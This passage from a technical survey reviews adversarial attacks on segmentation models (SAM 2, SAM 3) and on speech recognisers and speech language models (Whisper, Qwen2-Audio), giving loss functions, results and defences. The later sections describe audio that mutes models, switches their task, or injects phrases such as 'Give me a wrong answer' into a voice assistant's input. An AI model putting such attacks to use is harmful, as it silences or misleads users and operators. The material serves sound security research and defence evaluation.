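2. An attention component adjusts them using a memory bank. The bank holds the frame that the user marked, several recent frames with their predicted masks, and object pointers, which are short vectors that summarise what the object is.
3. The decoder produces the mask, and a separate output estimates whether the object is visible at all.
4. The model stores the result in the bank. The oldest recent frame drops out when the bank is full, but in the usual case of one marked frame, that frame stays.

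*Vanish into Thin Air* (Zhou, Hu et al., 2025) tested DarkSAM on frames from two video datasets, YouTube-VOS and MOSE. At a perturbation budget of 10, DarkSAM reduced SAM's performance by 98.25% but SAM 2's by only 22.26%. The paper attributes the difference mainly to SAM 2's stored prompt and memory, and reports two experiments to test this explanation.

In the first experiment, they computed DarkSAM noise on the first frame of a video and added it to all the later frames. Even at a budget of 32, the noise barely degraded the segmentation, which shows that noise fitted to one frame does not generalise to the others. They describe this as a first-frame attack failing to transfer, but because the later frames also carried the noise, the experiment does not show that memory repaired the damage from a single bad frame.

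The second experiment tests memory better. When Zhou and colleagues perturbed one randomly chosen frame in the middle of a video, SAM 2 still segmented it well, evidently with help from the clean frames in its memory. The current frame's mask became noticeably worse when they perturbed the earlier frames instead. They showed examples of both results but reported no averages.

Memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because DarkSAM also failed on single images, where, as Ravi and colleagues note, the memory is empty and SAM 2 works like SAM. When Zhou and colleagues optimised DarkSAM's noise against the smallest SAM 2 model with point prompts, the model kept an mIoU of 53.0% to 64.4% on single images and 52.0% to 67.5% on videos. The new image encoder and more varied training data, which Zhou and colleagues also mention, probably account for much of the difference.

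### UAP-SAM2: driving neighbouring frames apart

Zhou and colleagues then designed UAP-SAM2, an attack on SAM 2 that adds the same pattern to every video frame. Training uses a three-part loss. It divides the frame into regions and places one random prompt in each, so that the pattern doesn't depend on particular prompts. They tried between 8 and 512 regions, and 256 worked best.

The first pushes object pixels towards the background and, unlike DarkSAM, keeps background pixels where they are. It puts the most weight on pixels with scores near zero, which are easiest to move across the boundary.

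The second part changes the image features. The attack averages the features of several randomly altered copies of the clean frame. It then moves the perturbed frame's features away from that average and towards those of frames from unrelated videos. This part does not use a prompt, so it should help the noise work for any prompt.

The third part is aimed at the memory. With E(x) for the image features of frame x, and the sign arranged so that the attacker minimises the expression, it is

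$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\cos\big(E(x_{i+1}+\delta),\,E(x_i+\delta)\big)$$

Lowering this cosine similarity makes each frame look unlike the previous one, so the stored features become a poor guide to the current frame.

A fixed pattern can lower the similarity between neighbouring frames only by making the encoder exaggerate the small differences between the real frames. If nothing moves in the video, two neighbouring frames with the same noise are identical, and their cosine similarity stays at 1 whatever the noise. *Breaking Temporal Consistency* avoided this limit by using different noise for each frame. Despite this limit, Zhou and colleagues found that with their fixed pattern, the similarity of each perturbed frame to its neighbours and to the first frame fell steadily as the video went on. Removing any of the three parts of the loss weakened the attack.

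They tested it on 100 videos from each dataset, using 15 frames per video, and on separate images taken from the same sources. Without an attack, the models averaged an mIoU above 76%. The table gives the mIoU under attack, averaged over YouTube-VOS, MOSE and DAVIS, another video dataset. "Points" and "boxes" are the prompts that the attacker used to compute the noise, and the tests themselves used points:

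| Model | Video, points | Video, boxes | Images, points | Images, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 2, tiny | 37.7% | 47.8% | 42.0% | 52.7% |
| SAM 2, small | 38.0% | 33.7% | 42.6% | 34.9% |
| SAM 2.1, tiny | 49.0% | 46.4% | 39.2% | 46.7% |

The attack roughly halves the score, a clear improvement on DarkSAM but far from the near-total failure of the first SAM. Zhou and colleagues state that it is consistently stronger on video than on images, and see this as evidence that it disrupts the memory. The averages only partly support this, because with point prompts the two SAM 2 models did worse on video but SAM 2.1 did worse on images.

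UAP-SAM2's lead over other methods also varied. On MOSE videos, with noise computed from points, it left the tiny SAM 2 model with an mIoU of 33.7%, while UAPGD, a universal attack designed for classifiers, left 50.8%. On YouTube-VOS, the figures were 37.0% and 42.6%. On DAVIS images, UAP-SAM2 and an older attack on video segmentation were nearly equal, at 48.5% and 48.6%.

### SAM 3 and the presence score

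*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) can outline every object in an image or video that matches a short typed phrase, such as "yellow school bus". A detector finds the objects in each frame, and a tracker like SAM 2's follows them. The detector and tracker use the same image encoder.

The detector produces many candidates, each with its own score. Recognising a concept often takes context from the whole image, whereas locating an object requires attention to one place. Carion and colleagues therefore separated the two tasks. A component called the presence token estimates whether the concept appears anywhere in the image, and each candidate only has to judge whether it matches, assuming that the concept is present. With ℓᵢ for the raw score of candidate i, p for the raw presence score, and σ for the function that turns raw scores into probabilities, the final score is

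$$s_i=\sigma(\ell_i)\cdot\sigma(p)$$

Suppose three buses have candidate probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8, the presence probability is 0.98, and the threshold is 0.5. All three final scores are above 0.78, so the model outlines all three buses. If noise lowers the presence probability to 0.5, the final scores fall to 0.475, 0.45 and 0.4, and every bus disappears. Lowering the presence probability could therefore in principle hide every object at once, whereas hiding even one object from an ordinary detector requires suppressing all the boxes that cover it.

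In *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026) computed a universal pattern with a budget of 8 from 100 images, each with up to four phrases. Their loss lowers the final scores, shrinks and displaces the masks, and changes the image features. Over five datasets, average precision for masks, which works like the standard score for boxes, fell from 59.4% to 18.7%. It was 57.3% when the score part of the loss targeted only the presence probability, and 37.5% when it targeted only the candidates' own probabilities.

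Wang and colleagues don't explain why presence alone was a poor target. One possible reason is that σ is almost flat when the model is confident, which leaves the attacker with a very small gradient. The slope of σ with respect to p is only 0.0099 at a presence probability of 0.99, compared with 0.25 at a probability of 0.5.

### AdvPCS: training against the hardest prompts

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, wanted one pattern to work against points, boxes and phrases alike. Their attack, AdvPCS, trains on whichever prompts resist it most. With S for the detector's confidence that the object is there, the idea in simplified form is

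$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{x}\ \max_{q}\ S(x+\delta,\,q)$$

where q runs over several prompts for the same object. For phrases, a language model writes variants with a similar meaning. For points, the attack tries the left, centre and right of the object, and for boxes it tries the exact box and versions that are 15% and 30% larger. It keeps the prompt of each type with the highest confidence. If "dog" gives a confidence of 0.6 on the perturbed image and "brown dog" gives 0.8, the next step works against "brown dog". Once that falls below 0.6, "dog" becomes the target again. The noise cannot lower this loss by doing well against easy prompts only.

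The main loss then lowers the presence score r and the candidate score z for the three chosen prompts (t for text, p for point and b for box):

$$\sum_{j\in\{t,p,b\}}(r_j-\tau)^2+(z_t-\tau)^2+(z_p-\tau)^2+5\,(z_b-\tau)^2$$

The target τ is about −4.6, a probability of 1%. Because the loss applies to raw scores, its gradient is largest when the model is most confident, which avoids the flat region of σ. Box prompts get five times the weight because they were the hardest to defeat. Another term keeps the three candidate probabilities close together, so that the noise does not become effective against only one type of prompt.

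The last part misdirects the memory. From the second frame on, the attack compares how the object pointer and the stored features change between frames with and without the noise, and minimises the cosine between the two changes. If the pointer would normally change by (2, 1), the same change under the noise gives a cosine of 1, while a change of (−1, 2) gives 0, which means the memory is changing in an unrelated direction. UAP-SAM2 had compared perturbed frames only with one another, not with how the memory would have changed without noise.

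Zhou and colleagues computed the noise on SA-Co, the dataset released with SAM 3, with a budget of 10. They tested it on SAM 3, its update SAM 3.1, and EfficientSAM3, a more compact model derived from the SAM series. These are the average mIoU values for the three models:

| Prompt | Dataset | Video, no attack | Video, attack | Images, no attack | Images, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase | SA-Co | 70.2% | 4.6% | 78.4% | 4.0% |
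| Point | YouTube-VOS | 75.8% | 17.5% | 60.4% | 12.8% |
| Point | MOSE | 62.9% | 15.8% | 57.0% | 12.1% |
| Point | DAVIS | 67.6% | 25.9% | 51.7% | 11.6% |
| Box | YouTube-VOS | 77.9% | 37.3% | 82.2% | 25.4% |
| Box | MOSE | 65.9% | 27.3% | 76.7% | 27.3% |
| Box | DAVIS | 77.0% | 42.0% | 80.8% | 23.9% |

With phrase prompts, the attack cut the average from 70.24% to 4.61% on SA-Co video, and from 68.48% to zero on SAM 3 itself. It was much weaker against box prompts, where the average on video stayed as high as 42%. This difference makes sense because a phrase gives no position, so the model has to recognise the object before it can outline it.

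However, Zhou and colleagues tested phrases only on SA-Co, which also supplied the training data, and points and boxes only on the other three datasets. Some of the attack's greater success against phrases may therefore come from familiar data. Within the other three datasets, boxes were still clearly harder to defeat than points. Extra points also helped, raising SAM 3's average mIoU on video under attack from 7.5% with one point to 19.7% with five.

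### How much an attack on SAM 3 has to be designed for it

The two papers on SAM 3 report different results for UAP-SAM2, an older attack. Zhou and colleagues refitted it to SAM 3 and found that it cut the mIoU for phrases on SA-Co video to 1.18%, almost as low as AdvPCS did. When Wang and colleagues refitted it, average precision on images fell only from 59.4% to 56.8%.

The measures and test data differ, but the amount of training may matter more. Wang and colleagues trained every method on 100 images in a single pass, with two updates per image and a budget of 8. Zhou and colleagues used 1,500 frames, 15 passes and a budget of 10. An attack that seems ineffective after about 200 updates might work well after many more. Results at a smaller budget also suggest that training matters. At a budget of 4, Wang and colleagues' own noise had hardly any effect, leaving an average precision of 56.7%,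 whereas AdvPCS still did substantial damage.

Other results suggest that the shared image features matter more than the presence score. When Wang and colleagues removed each part of their loss in turn, the attack weakened most without the feature part. GRAT, a 2024 attack on SAM and its derivatives, predates SAM 3, so it was not designed to target the presence score. After refitting, it still lowered average precision to 21.8%, only three percentage points above the figure for Wang and colleagues' attack.

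Training with phrases did help the attack. With one phrase per training image, the noise reduced average precision to 46.0%, and with four it reduced it to 18.7%. When the researchers assigned the phrases to the wrong images, average precision was 27.7%. Noise computed with a grid of points and no phrases still reduced it to between 26.4% and 27.9% when users typed phrases. The noise can therefore work against a type of prompt that the attacker never used, as one would expect if most of the damage happens before the prompt enters the model.

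### What memory does to the noise

SAM 2 uses its memory of earlier frames, as well as the current frame, to find an object. If a single frame in the middle of a video is noisy, SAM 2 can rely on the clean frames before it, but if the attacker perturbs every frame, the memory holds only noisy frames. Detectors that combine several frames had the same weakness.

SAM 2 normally keeps the marked frame in memory for the rest of the video, so damage to that frame could in principle persist long after the noise has stopped. SAM 3 has some protection against this. According to Carion and colleagues, its memory keeps only frames in which the object is confidently present, and its detector periodically gives the tracker fresh masks to replace the tracker's own predictions.

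Wang and colleagues measured how much damage remains. They added their image noise to the first frames of 15-frame clips and scored SAM 3 only on the clean frames that followed:

| Frames with noise | Clean frames scored | Average precision, no attack | Average precision, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1 | 14 | 47.5% | 43.5% |
| First 7 | 8 | 48.3% | 43.0% |
| First 14 | 1 | 53.9% | 43.6% |

Noise on the first frame alone lowered the score on the next 14 frames by an average of 4 percentage points, and noise on 14 frames lowered the score on the last one by 10.4 points. Memory carries some damage forward, but on clean frames the model keeps at least four fifths of its normal score. The larger drop may occur because more noisy frames corrupt the memory more thoroughly, or because the one frame scored comes directly after the noise, while most of the 14 frames scored in the first case come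 later, when the model has had time to recover. Scoring the same frame in every case would separate these two explanations. A pattern computed to attack memory might do more lasting damage, since this noise was not designed for that purpose.

The AdvPCS results suggest that memory can still help when every frame is noisy. These are the figures for box prompts, averaged over YouTube-VOS, MOSE and DAVIS:

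| Model | Video, no attack | Video, attack | Images, no attack | Images, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 83.9% | 35.3% | 87.6% | 5.4% |
| SAM 3.1 | 86.5% | 52.4% | 85.0% | 15.5% |
| EfficientSAM3 | 50.4% | 18.8% | 67.2% | 55.7% |

SAM 3 and SAM 3.1 kept far more of their performance on video than on single images, the opposite of what one would expect if memory mainly accumulated errors. A box around the object in the first frame may help the tracker enough that it can follow the object even with noisy features. But EfficientSAM3 showed the reverse pattern, and Zhou and colleagues optimised the noise separately for images and video, so the difference may come from the noise as much as from the memory. Testing the same model and noise with the memory switched on and off would settle the question, but neither group reports such a test.

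### Public weights and transfer

All of these attacks use the model's own weights, which are easy to obtain. Ravi and colleagues released SAM 2 under an open licence. Meta's download page for SAM 3, *facebook/sam3*, requires users to log in and agree to share their contact details. It is therefore reasonable to assume that an attacker has full access to the model in a product built on one of these models without further training, though this assumption is often unrealistic for other commercial systems.

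The noise transfers between closely related models, so it can work even if a company uses a different version from the one the attacker downloaded. The pattern that Wang and colleagues computed on SAM 3 lowered the average precision of SAM 3.1 from 45.8% to 13.7% without any adjustment. Zhou and colleagues also found transfer between SAM 3, SAM 3.1 and EfficientSAM3. Earlier, UAP-SAM2 had transferred to SAM2Long, a variant for long videos. However, DarkSAM's failure on SAM 2 suggests that a new generation with a different encoder and training data can make an existing attack ineffective, at least until someone designs a new one.

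### Simple defences

Most of the defences tested so far hurt the model more than they help it. Changing the contrast or brightness did not stop DarkSAM. Against AdvPCS, Zhou and colleagues tried simulated splashes and stronger colours. At the highest strength, these lowered the mIoU without an attack from about 70% to 40%, while the mIoU under attack stayed below 15%. Pruning, which removes the less important weights, made the model useless before it stopped the noise from working.

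Wang and colleagues tried three defences that suit SAM 3 better. The first rephrases the prompt in several ways, for example as "a photo of" the object, and keeps only masks that score well on average. It reduced average precision on clean images from 59.4% to 16.6%, which is lower than the undefended model scored under attack. The second discards objects whose scores or masks change abruptly between frames. When only the first frame had noise, it narrowed the gap in score between clean and attacked videos from 4.0 to 2.5 percentage points, but lowered the score on attacked videos from 43.5% to 28.9%.

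The third defence retrains the parts of the detector that produce the scores on both clean and perturbed images, and leaves the image encoder unchanged. It preserved normal accuracy, but average precision under the original noise rose only from 18.7% to 20.8%, as one would expect if the noise does most of its damage in the encoder. Under new noise computed against the retrained model, average precision was 32.3%. An attacker could still use the original noise, which worked better, so the new search must have missed stronger patterns. The 20.8% figure is therefore the fairer measure of the defence.

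A defence that changes the encoder may work better. *Robust SAM* (2025) trains the original SAM on adversarial images that work against both point and box prompts. It adjusts only 512 singular values so that the model keeps most of its normal ability. The paper reports a significant gain in robustness, but its defence experiments do not cover SAM 3 or phrase prompts.

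## 2024 to 2026: short sounds that silence or redirect speech foundation models

SAM 3's presence score affects every object in an image, but attacking it alone worked poorly. Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, also makes a single decision that can empty its entire output, and a short sound can control that decision almost every time.

Whisper, like LAS, is an encoder-decoder model. It was trained on about 680,000 hours of speech in many languages. Its encoder processes a recording in windows of up to 30 seconds. The decoder then generates the transcript one token at a time, starting from a few special tokens that the software supplies. These mark the start and specify the language and the task, either transcription or translation into English. The decoder stops when it outputs a special end token.

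Each token depends on the recording x, the supplied tokens y₀ and everything written so far, so a transcript of M tokens has the probability

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_M\mid x)=\prod_{m=1}^{M}P(y_m\mid x,\,y_0,\,y_1,\dots,y_{m-1})$$

An empty transcript consists of only the end token, so its probability is the probability of that one token. An attacker can therefore control the whole output by making the decoder choose the end token first, a weakness that CTC recognisers don't have.

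### Muting Whisper

Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, looked for a sound a that has this effect whatever speech follows it. With a ⊕ x for the sound placed before recording x, they solved

$$\min_{\|a\|_\infty\le 0.02}\ -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(y_1=\text{end}\mid a\oplus x_i,\,y_0)$$

The loss is highest for recordings that Whisper still transcribes, so the optimisation concentrates on them.

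The sound lasts 0.64 seconds, or 10,240 samples. Its amplitude limit, 0.02 of full scale, is about twice what Neekhara and colleagues needed against DeepSpeech, but the sound ends before the speech begins. Raina and colleagues trained the sounds on the 2,864 recordings in one LibriSpeech development set and tested them on 2,939 others. More training only made the sounds more effective, probably because they have so few values to overfit.

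They computed a separate sound for each of eight versions of Whisper, with 39 million to 769 million parameters. These are the shares of test recordings that produced an empty transcript:

| Size | English-only version | Multilingual version |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Base | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Small | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| Medium | 99.5% | 97.8% |

A random sound in the same place had no effect, so the result does not come from an unexpected noise at the start.

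The attack failed mostly on long recordings. For the multilingual tiny model, transcripts made without the attack sound averaged 74.6 words for the failures and 17.8 for the successes. For the medium model, the averages were 43.2 and 17.2 words. The sound still shortened the failures' transcripts to an average of 11.0 words for the tiny model and 25.0 for the medium model, mainly by deleting words rather than changing them. Some failures may occur because Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows, so a longer recording has a second window that starts without the attack sound. But at the test set's average pace, 43 words take only about 15 seconds, so the attack on the medium model must often have failed for another reason. The tiny model's average for failures comes from only about 12 recordings.

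Raina and colleagues measured how sensitive the first token's probability is to small changes in the audio. When the attack on the multilingual medium model succeeded, the average sensitivity was 3,371 for the attack sound and 143 for the speech. When it failed, the figures were 314 and 803. A successful attack sound therefore makes the speech nearly irrelevant to the model's choice of first token, which is consistent with the attention weights Lu and colleagues observed in LAS.

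### Other recordings, other tasks and other models

The sounds also worked on speech other than the audiobooks in LibriSpeech, muting between 92.4% and 100% of samples from TED talks, British television and crowdsourced recordings.

The sounds were less reliable when Whisper was translating French, German, Russian or Korean speech into English. The tiny model's sound still muted at least 94.2% of recordings in each language, but the medium model's sound muted only 10.5% to 50.7%. Raina and colleagues suggest that success falls as the language becomes less like English. Their figures support this only in part, since the small model was easiest to mute on Korean and the medium model was hardest to mute on French. The effects of language and task also can't be separated, because the test changed both together.

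The sounds did not transfer between models. A sound computed on the tiny model muted no recordings on the base, small or medium models, and one computed on the medium model muted none on the smaller models. Raina and colleagues attribute this to the end token having no pronunciation. Every model has to associate "boy" with roughly the same sound, but nothing in the training data ties the end token to a particular sound. In the models' internal representations, "boy" was close to "boys" at all four sizes, while the end token had different neighbours in each. A single sound optimised on up to four models together muted at most two of them.

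### Quieter sounds and partial suppression

*Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Wong and Shen, 2025) found that the original sound was louder and longer than necessary for small models. On the English-only tiny and small versions of Whisper, muting still worked with a sound about 0.4 seconds long and an amplitude limit of about 0.005, 12 dB below the original. The sound still worked best at the start of the recording.

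They also tried a looser goal. An end token in fourth place still discards nearly the whole transcript, so the attacker can reward it at any of the first T positions:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t=\text{end}\mid a\oplus x,\,y_0,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

At a limit of 0.005, this version left 97.9% of the tiny model's transcripts empty, compared with 80.4% for the stricter goal. On the small model, it left 22.5% empty, compared with 94.8%, but its optimisation had not converged. Wong and Shen believe that partial suppression allows even quieter and shorter sounds. Most of their results come from single runs on a small part of the dataset, so the advantage is uncertain.

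### Switching from transcription to translation

*Controlling Whisper* (Raina and Gales, 2024) describes a sound that is prepended to French speech to make Whisper's medium model translate it into English. The software had set the model to transcribe, and the attacker could not change that setting. Raina and Gales optimised the sound so that the decoder would output the translation it normally produces in translation mode.

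They tried three strengths. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, with higher scores being better:

| Sound | Amplitude limit | Length | Output in English | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, transcription mode | – | – | 0% | 0.4 |
| Weak | 0.02 | 0.64 s | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Medium | 0.2 | 0.64 s | 62.4% | 11.0 |
| Strong | 2.0 | 5.12 s | 98.2% | 17.5 |
| None, translation mode | – | – | 100% | 17.4 |

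Audio samples normally lie between −1 and 1, so a limit of 2.0 is effectively no limit. The strong sound is eight times as long as the one that mutes the same model, and probably far louder, so switching the model's task is evidently harder than ending its output.

For any given recording, the output almost always switched completely or not at all. One possible reason is that each token depends on those before it, so once the decoder has written a few English words, it is unlikely to return to French. The attacker may again need to control only the first few tokens.

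New sounds for German, Russian and Korean also led to English output at least 95% of the time, but the translations were worse than Whisper's normal ones. The decoder sometimes turned the attack sound into words. The translations of 167 Russian recordings contained the opening phrase "however, it is clear that", which appeared only once without the attack.

### Speech language models

A speech language model connects a speech encoder to a general language model, so the user can type any instruction about a recording. In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025), Ma, Qian and colleagues attacked two of these models, Qwen2-Audio and IBM's Granite-Speech. Qwen2-Audio combines the encoder of Whisper large-v3 with a language model of about 7 billion parameters, and Granite-Speech combines its own encoder with a language model of about 8 billion.

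Both models also stop at an end token, so the same attack applies. Ma and colleagues set no amplitude limit in their main tests. These are the shares of LibriSpeech recordings that they muted with sounds of different lengths, using two methods of choosing the output:

| Length of sound | Qwen2-Audio, greedy | Qwen2-Audio, beam search | Granite-Speech, greedy | Granite-Speech, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
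| 0.64 s | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1.6 s | 95.5% | 95.8% | 74.0% | 17.3% |
| 3.2 s | 100% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 46.0% |
| 6.4 s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81.1% |

The shortest sound did not mute Qwen2-Audio on any recording, but it raised the WER from 6.6% to 22.1% with greedy decoding. Ma and colleagues attribute the need for longer sounds to the size of the models, which are about nine times as large as Whisper medium. Loudness mattered much less than length. With a 3.2-second sound, Qwen2-Audio returned nothing for 98.3% of recordings at a loudness limit of 0.02 and 97.2% at 0.005.

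The search method matters because greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, while beam search keeps several partial transcripts and compares their overall scores. Suppose that the end token has a probability of 0.6 at the first step and the best word has 0.3. Greedy decoding stops there, with an empty transcript. If the word leads to a transcript of 20 tokens, and the other 19 each have a probability of 0.95, the whole transcript has a probability of 0.3 × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.11. That is still less than 0.6, but programs often divide the logarithm of the probability by the length, to avoid favouring short texts:

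$$\frac{\ln 0.6}{1}\approx-0.51,\qquad \frac{\ln 0.11}{20}\approx-0.11$$

The longer transcript now scores higher and wins. In this example, if the word had all the remaining probability, the end token would need a probability of about 0.86 to win, instead of just over 0.5.

Ma and colleagues attribute the drop on Granite-Speech to a setting they used that favours longer outputs. But beam search is not a general defence. Qwen2-Audio was as easy to mute with beam search as without it, presumably because the sound made the end token nearly certain. Raina and colleagues had also used beam search in their tests on Whisper.

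When the sound did not fully mute Granite-Speech, the model sometimes repeated phrases. With the 3.2-second sound and beam search, its non-empty transcripts must have averaged about 30 words, compared with 17.8 normally. A failed attempt to silence a model can thus lengthen its transcripts, somewhat as a patch can make video language models give overlong answers.

Changing the user's instruction did little to stop the attack. Ma and colleagues computed the Qwen2-Audio sound with a request to transcribe the speech, but it also muted at least 97% of English recordings when the model was asked to translate them into French. When the model was asked to identify the speaker's gender, the sound muted 85.2% to 97.3% of recordings in four English datasets.

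Another sound made Qwen2-Audio transcribe English speech that it had been told to translate into French. The estimated share of French in the output fell from 80.8% to 0.2%, and the WER of the English transcripts was 6.3%, close to the 5.2% for an ordinary transcription request. This change may be easier than the one in *Controlling Whisper*, because Qwen2-Audio answered partly in English even without an attack.

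The sound's effect on other requests depended on the texts used to train it. With the model's own transcripts as targets, Qwen2-Audio still identified the speaker's gender about 90% of the time, but usually replied in English when asked for French. With human transcripts as targets, gender accuracy fell to between 55.6% and 66.6%, because the model often transcribed the speech instead of answering.

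### Silencing only some speakers

All the sounds described so far are meant to affect every recording. Ma and colleagues also computed selective sounds, which silence Qwen2-Audio only for one gender or language. The training target depends on the recording:

$$y_{\text{target}}(x)=\begin{cases}\text{end token}&\text{if the speaker belongs to the chosen group}\\ \text{normal transcript}&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

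The attacker uses labels for gender or language during training but does not need them afterwards. The table shows how often 3.2-second sounds silenced the chosen group, and how the error rate changed for the group that the attacker wanted to leave alone:

| Group to silence | Group to leave alone | Silenced, no amplitude limit | Silenced, limit 0.02 | Errors in the other group, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
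| Women | Men | 92.2% | 85.4% | 5.9% to 19.4% |
| Men | Women | 71.2% | 68.4% | 4.5% to 6.6% |
| English | French | 85.4% | 21.6% | 10.3% to 12.6% |
| French | English | 62.1% | 32.5% | 5.6% to 19.0% |
| English | Chinese | 85.4% | 18.1% | 9.9% to 10.3% |
| Chinese | English | 92.6% | 63.7% | 5.6% to 14.9% |

The separation was imperfect. For example, the sound meant to silence women also silenced 14.7% of men's recordings. The amplitude limit had little effect on selection by gender but greatly weakened selection by language. Ma and colleagues argue that English and Chinese are easier to separate than English and French because they differ more. But without an amplitude limit, English was equally easy to silence in both pairs, so the argument depends on the difference between French and Chinese.

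A fixed sound can be selective because the model combines it with features of the voice that follows. Without an attack, Qwen2-Audio identified the speaker's gender correctly 92.7% of the time, so its features evidently contain information about gender. With the sound targeting women, transcripts tended to be longer when the model was more confident that the speaker was male. Such an attack could be hard to notice, because an operator who tested the system with voices from the unaffected group would see mostly normal transcripts.

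### Attacks through the encoder alone

These attacks need the weights of the complete model, but many companies might combine a public speech encoder with a private language model. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) therefore attacked Qwen2-Audio using gradients from its encoder only.

They first generated a recording of the target phrase with a speech synthesiser and computed its encoder features H, one vector for each of L frames. They then looked for additive noise δ that gives other recordings nearly the same features. With E for the encoder, the noise minimises the average over training recordings of

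$$\frac1L\sum_{t=1}^{L}\Big(1-\cos\big(E(x+\delta)_t,\,H_t\big)\Big)$$

If the match is close enough, the language model receives almost the same input as if someone had spoken the phrase. At a limit of 0.02, the output matched "Unlock the door" for 92.6% of recordings and "I will delete your data" for 91.5%, averaged over three datasets not used for training. For "Hey Qwen", the rate was 72.8%, counting variant spellings of the name. Random noise at the same limit never produced any of the phrases.

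This loosens the white-box requirement but doesn't remove it. Ziv and colleagues tested one model with its own encoder. They did not test whether the noise still works after a company retrains the encoder or connects it to another language model. The noise also covers the speech, so it is harder to use on a live conversation than a sound played before the speech.

### Newer recognisers and playback in a room

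In October 2026, Liu and colleagues reported attacks on Whisper large-v3, its faster turbo version and Meta's Omnilingual ASR. The sounds they used to replace a whole transcript rely on the end token, as the prepended noise used against LAS did.

Liu and colleagues also used half-second sounds to push the encoder's features as far as possible from their normal values. These sounds produced WERs between 99.7% and 103.4% on the six Whisper models. An empty transcript has a WER of exactly 100%, so the sounds may often have muted the models, though they do not report the share of empty transcripts. When they instead optimised the sound to make the correct transcript unlikely, the turbo model's WER reached only 7.5%.

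For playback through a loudspeaker, they trained the sounds with distortions like those used for AdvPulse. They also added up to two seconds of silence before and after each sound, so that it would not have to end exactly when the speech began. The sounds imitated a phone notification or a car horn. The table shows how often one inserted a chosen phrase before the real transcript:

| Setting | Background noise | Whisper base | Whisper turbo | Omnilingual ASR, small version |
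|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 42 dB | 92% | 91% | 95% |
| Flat | 60 dB | 90% | 84% | 92% |
| Car, engine off | 46 dB | 97% | – | 100% |
| Car, idling | 50 dB | 100% | – | 96.7% |
| Car, driving | 66 dB | 83.3% | – | 76.7% |

Replacing the whole transcript worked in 73.3% to 96.7% of attempts, depending on the setting and model. But the indoor loudspeaker was only 20 centimetres from the victim's laptop for inserted phrases and 10 centimetres for replaced transcripts. AdvPulse became much less effective as the distance grew from one metre to five, and Liu and colleagues report no tests at such distances. They used only two speech recordings indoors and one in the car, playing each several times. These results show that the sounds can work when played through a loudspeaker at close range, but they are weak evidence of how well the sounds work with varied speech.

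A test with live speech partly fills that gap. Five people with different accents spoke freely to a laptop running Whisper base while a nearby loudspeaker played the sound, either as they began speaking or during a pause. The attack worked on all five speakers, none of whose voices were in the training data.

The sounds were not well hidden, as twenty listeners rated their naturalness between 2.4 and 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.1 for real environmental sounds. Even so, a person who hears an odd notification sound may have no reason to connect it with a false transcript.

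In one demonstration, a voice assistant passed Whisper's transcript to a language model. A sound made Whisper add "Give me a wrong answer" before a question about the capital of the United States, and the assistant answered "Albuquerque, New Mexico". Zoom's transcription, running at the same time, recorded only the real question. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the inserted phrase is not an obvious spoken command, but it also shows that the attack did not transfer to Zoom's recogniser.

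### Limits on access, defences and privacy

Attackers still need access to at least the encoder to produce these precise effects. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, found that noise computed on CTC recognisers left the WER of Whisper small within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4%, even though most of the noise was tailored to individual recordings. *DUAP* spoiled transcripts from commercial services, but it used noise several times as powerful as the speech and did not show that the services wrote a chosen phrase. Keeping a commercial model's weights secret therefore offers some protection, which an application built on an unmodified public version of Whisper lacks.

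Simple filters have had mixed results. Wong and Shen found that removing frequencies above about 6.5 to 7 kHz weakened the muting sound on the tiny model, while a standard form of telephone compression had no effect. Their attacker did not know about the filter, but Liu and colleagues trained their playback sounds with random filters that covered this range, so the same defence would probably work less well against those sounds. Liu and colleagues also reported that short clicks over the attack sound noticeably lowered its success, but gave no figures.

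They also suggest running a CTC decoder alongside the attention decoder and rejecting a transcript when the two disagree. This should work against muting, since CTC is so hard to silence with a short sound. A check that needs less computation would be to flag any recording that contains speech but has an empty transcript. Raina and colleagues found that Whisper's own speech detector never classified a muted recording as silence, so Whisper already provides the necessary information. Either check might miss a phrase inserted before a correct transcript, because CTC models are also vulnerable to that attack.

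Raina and colleagues also propose muting to protect privacy. Someone could place the sound before a private recording so that an eavesdropper's software returns nothing, while a person can still understand every word. The same method could hide hate speech from automatic moderation. The protection is fragile because the sound works only on the model it was made for. An eavesdropper could switch to another version of Whisper or cut off the first second of the recording.
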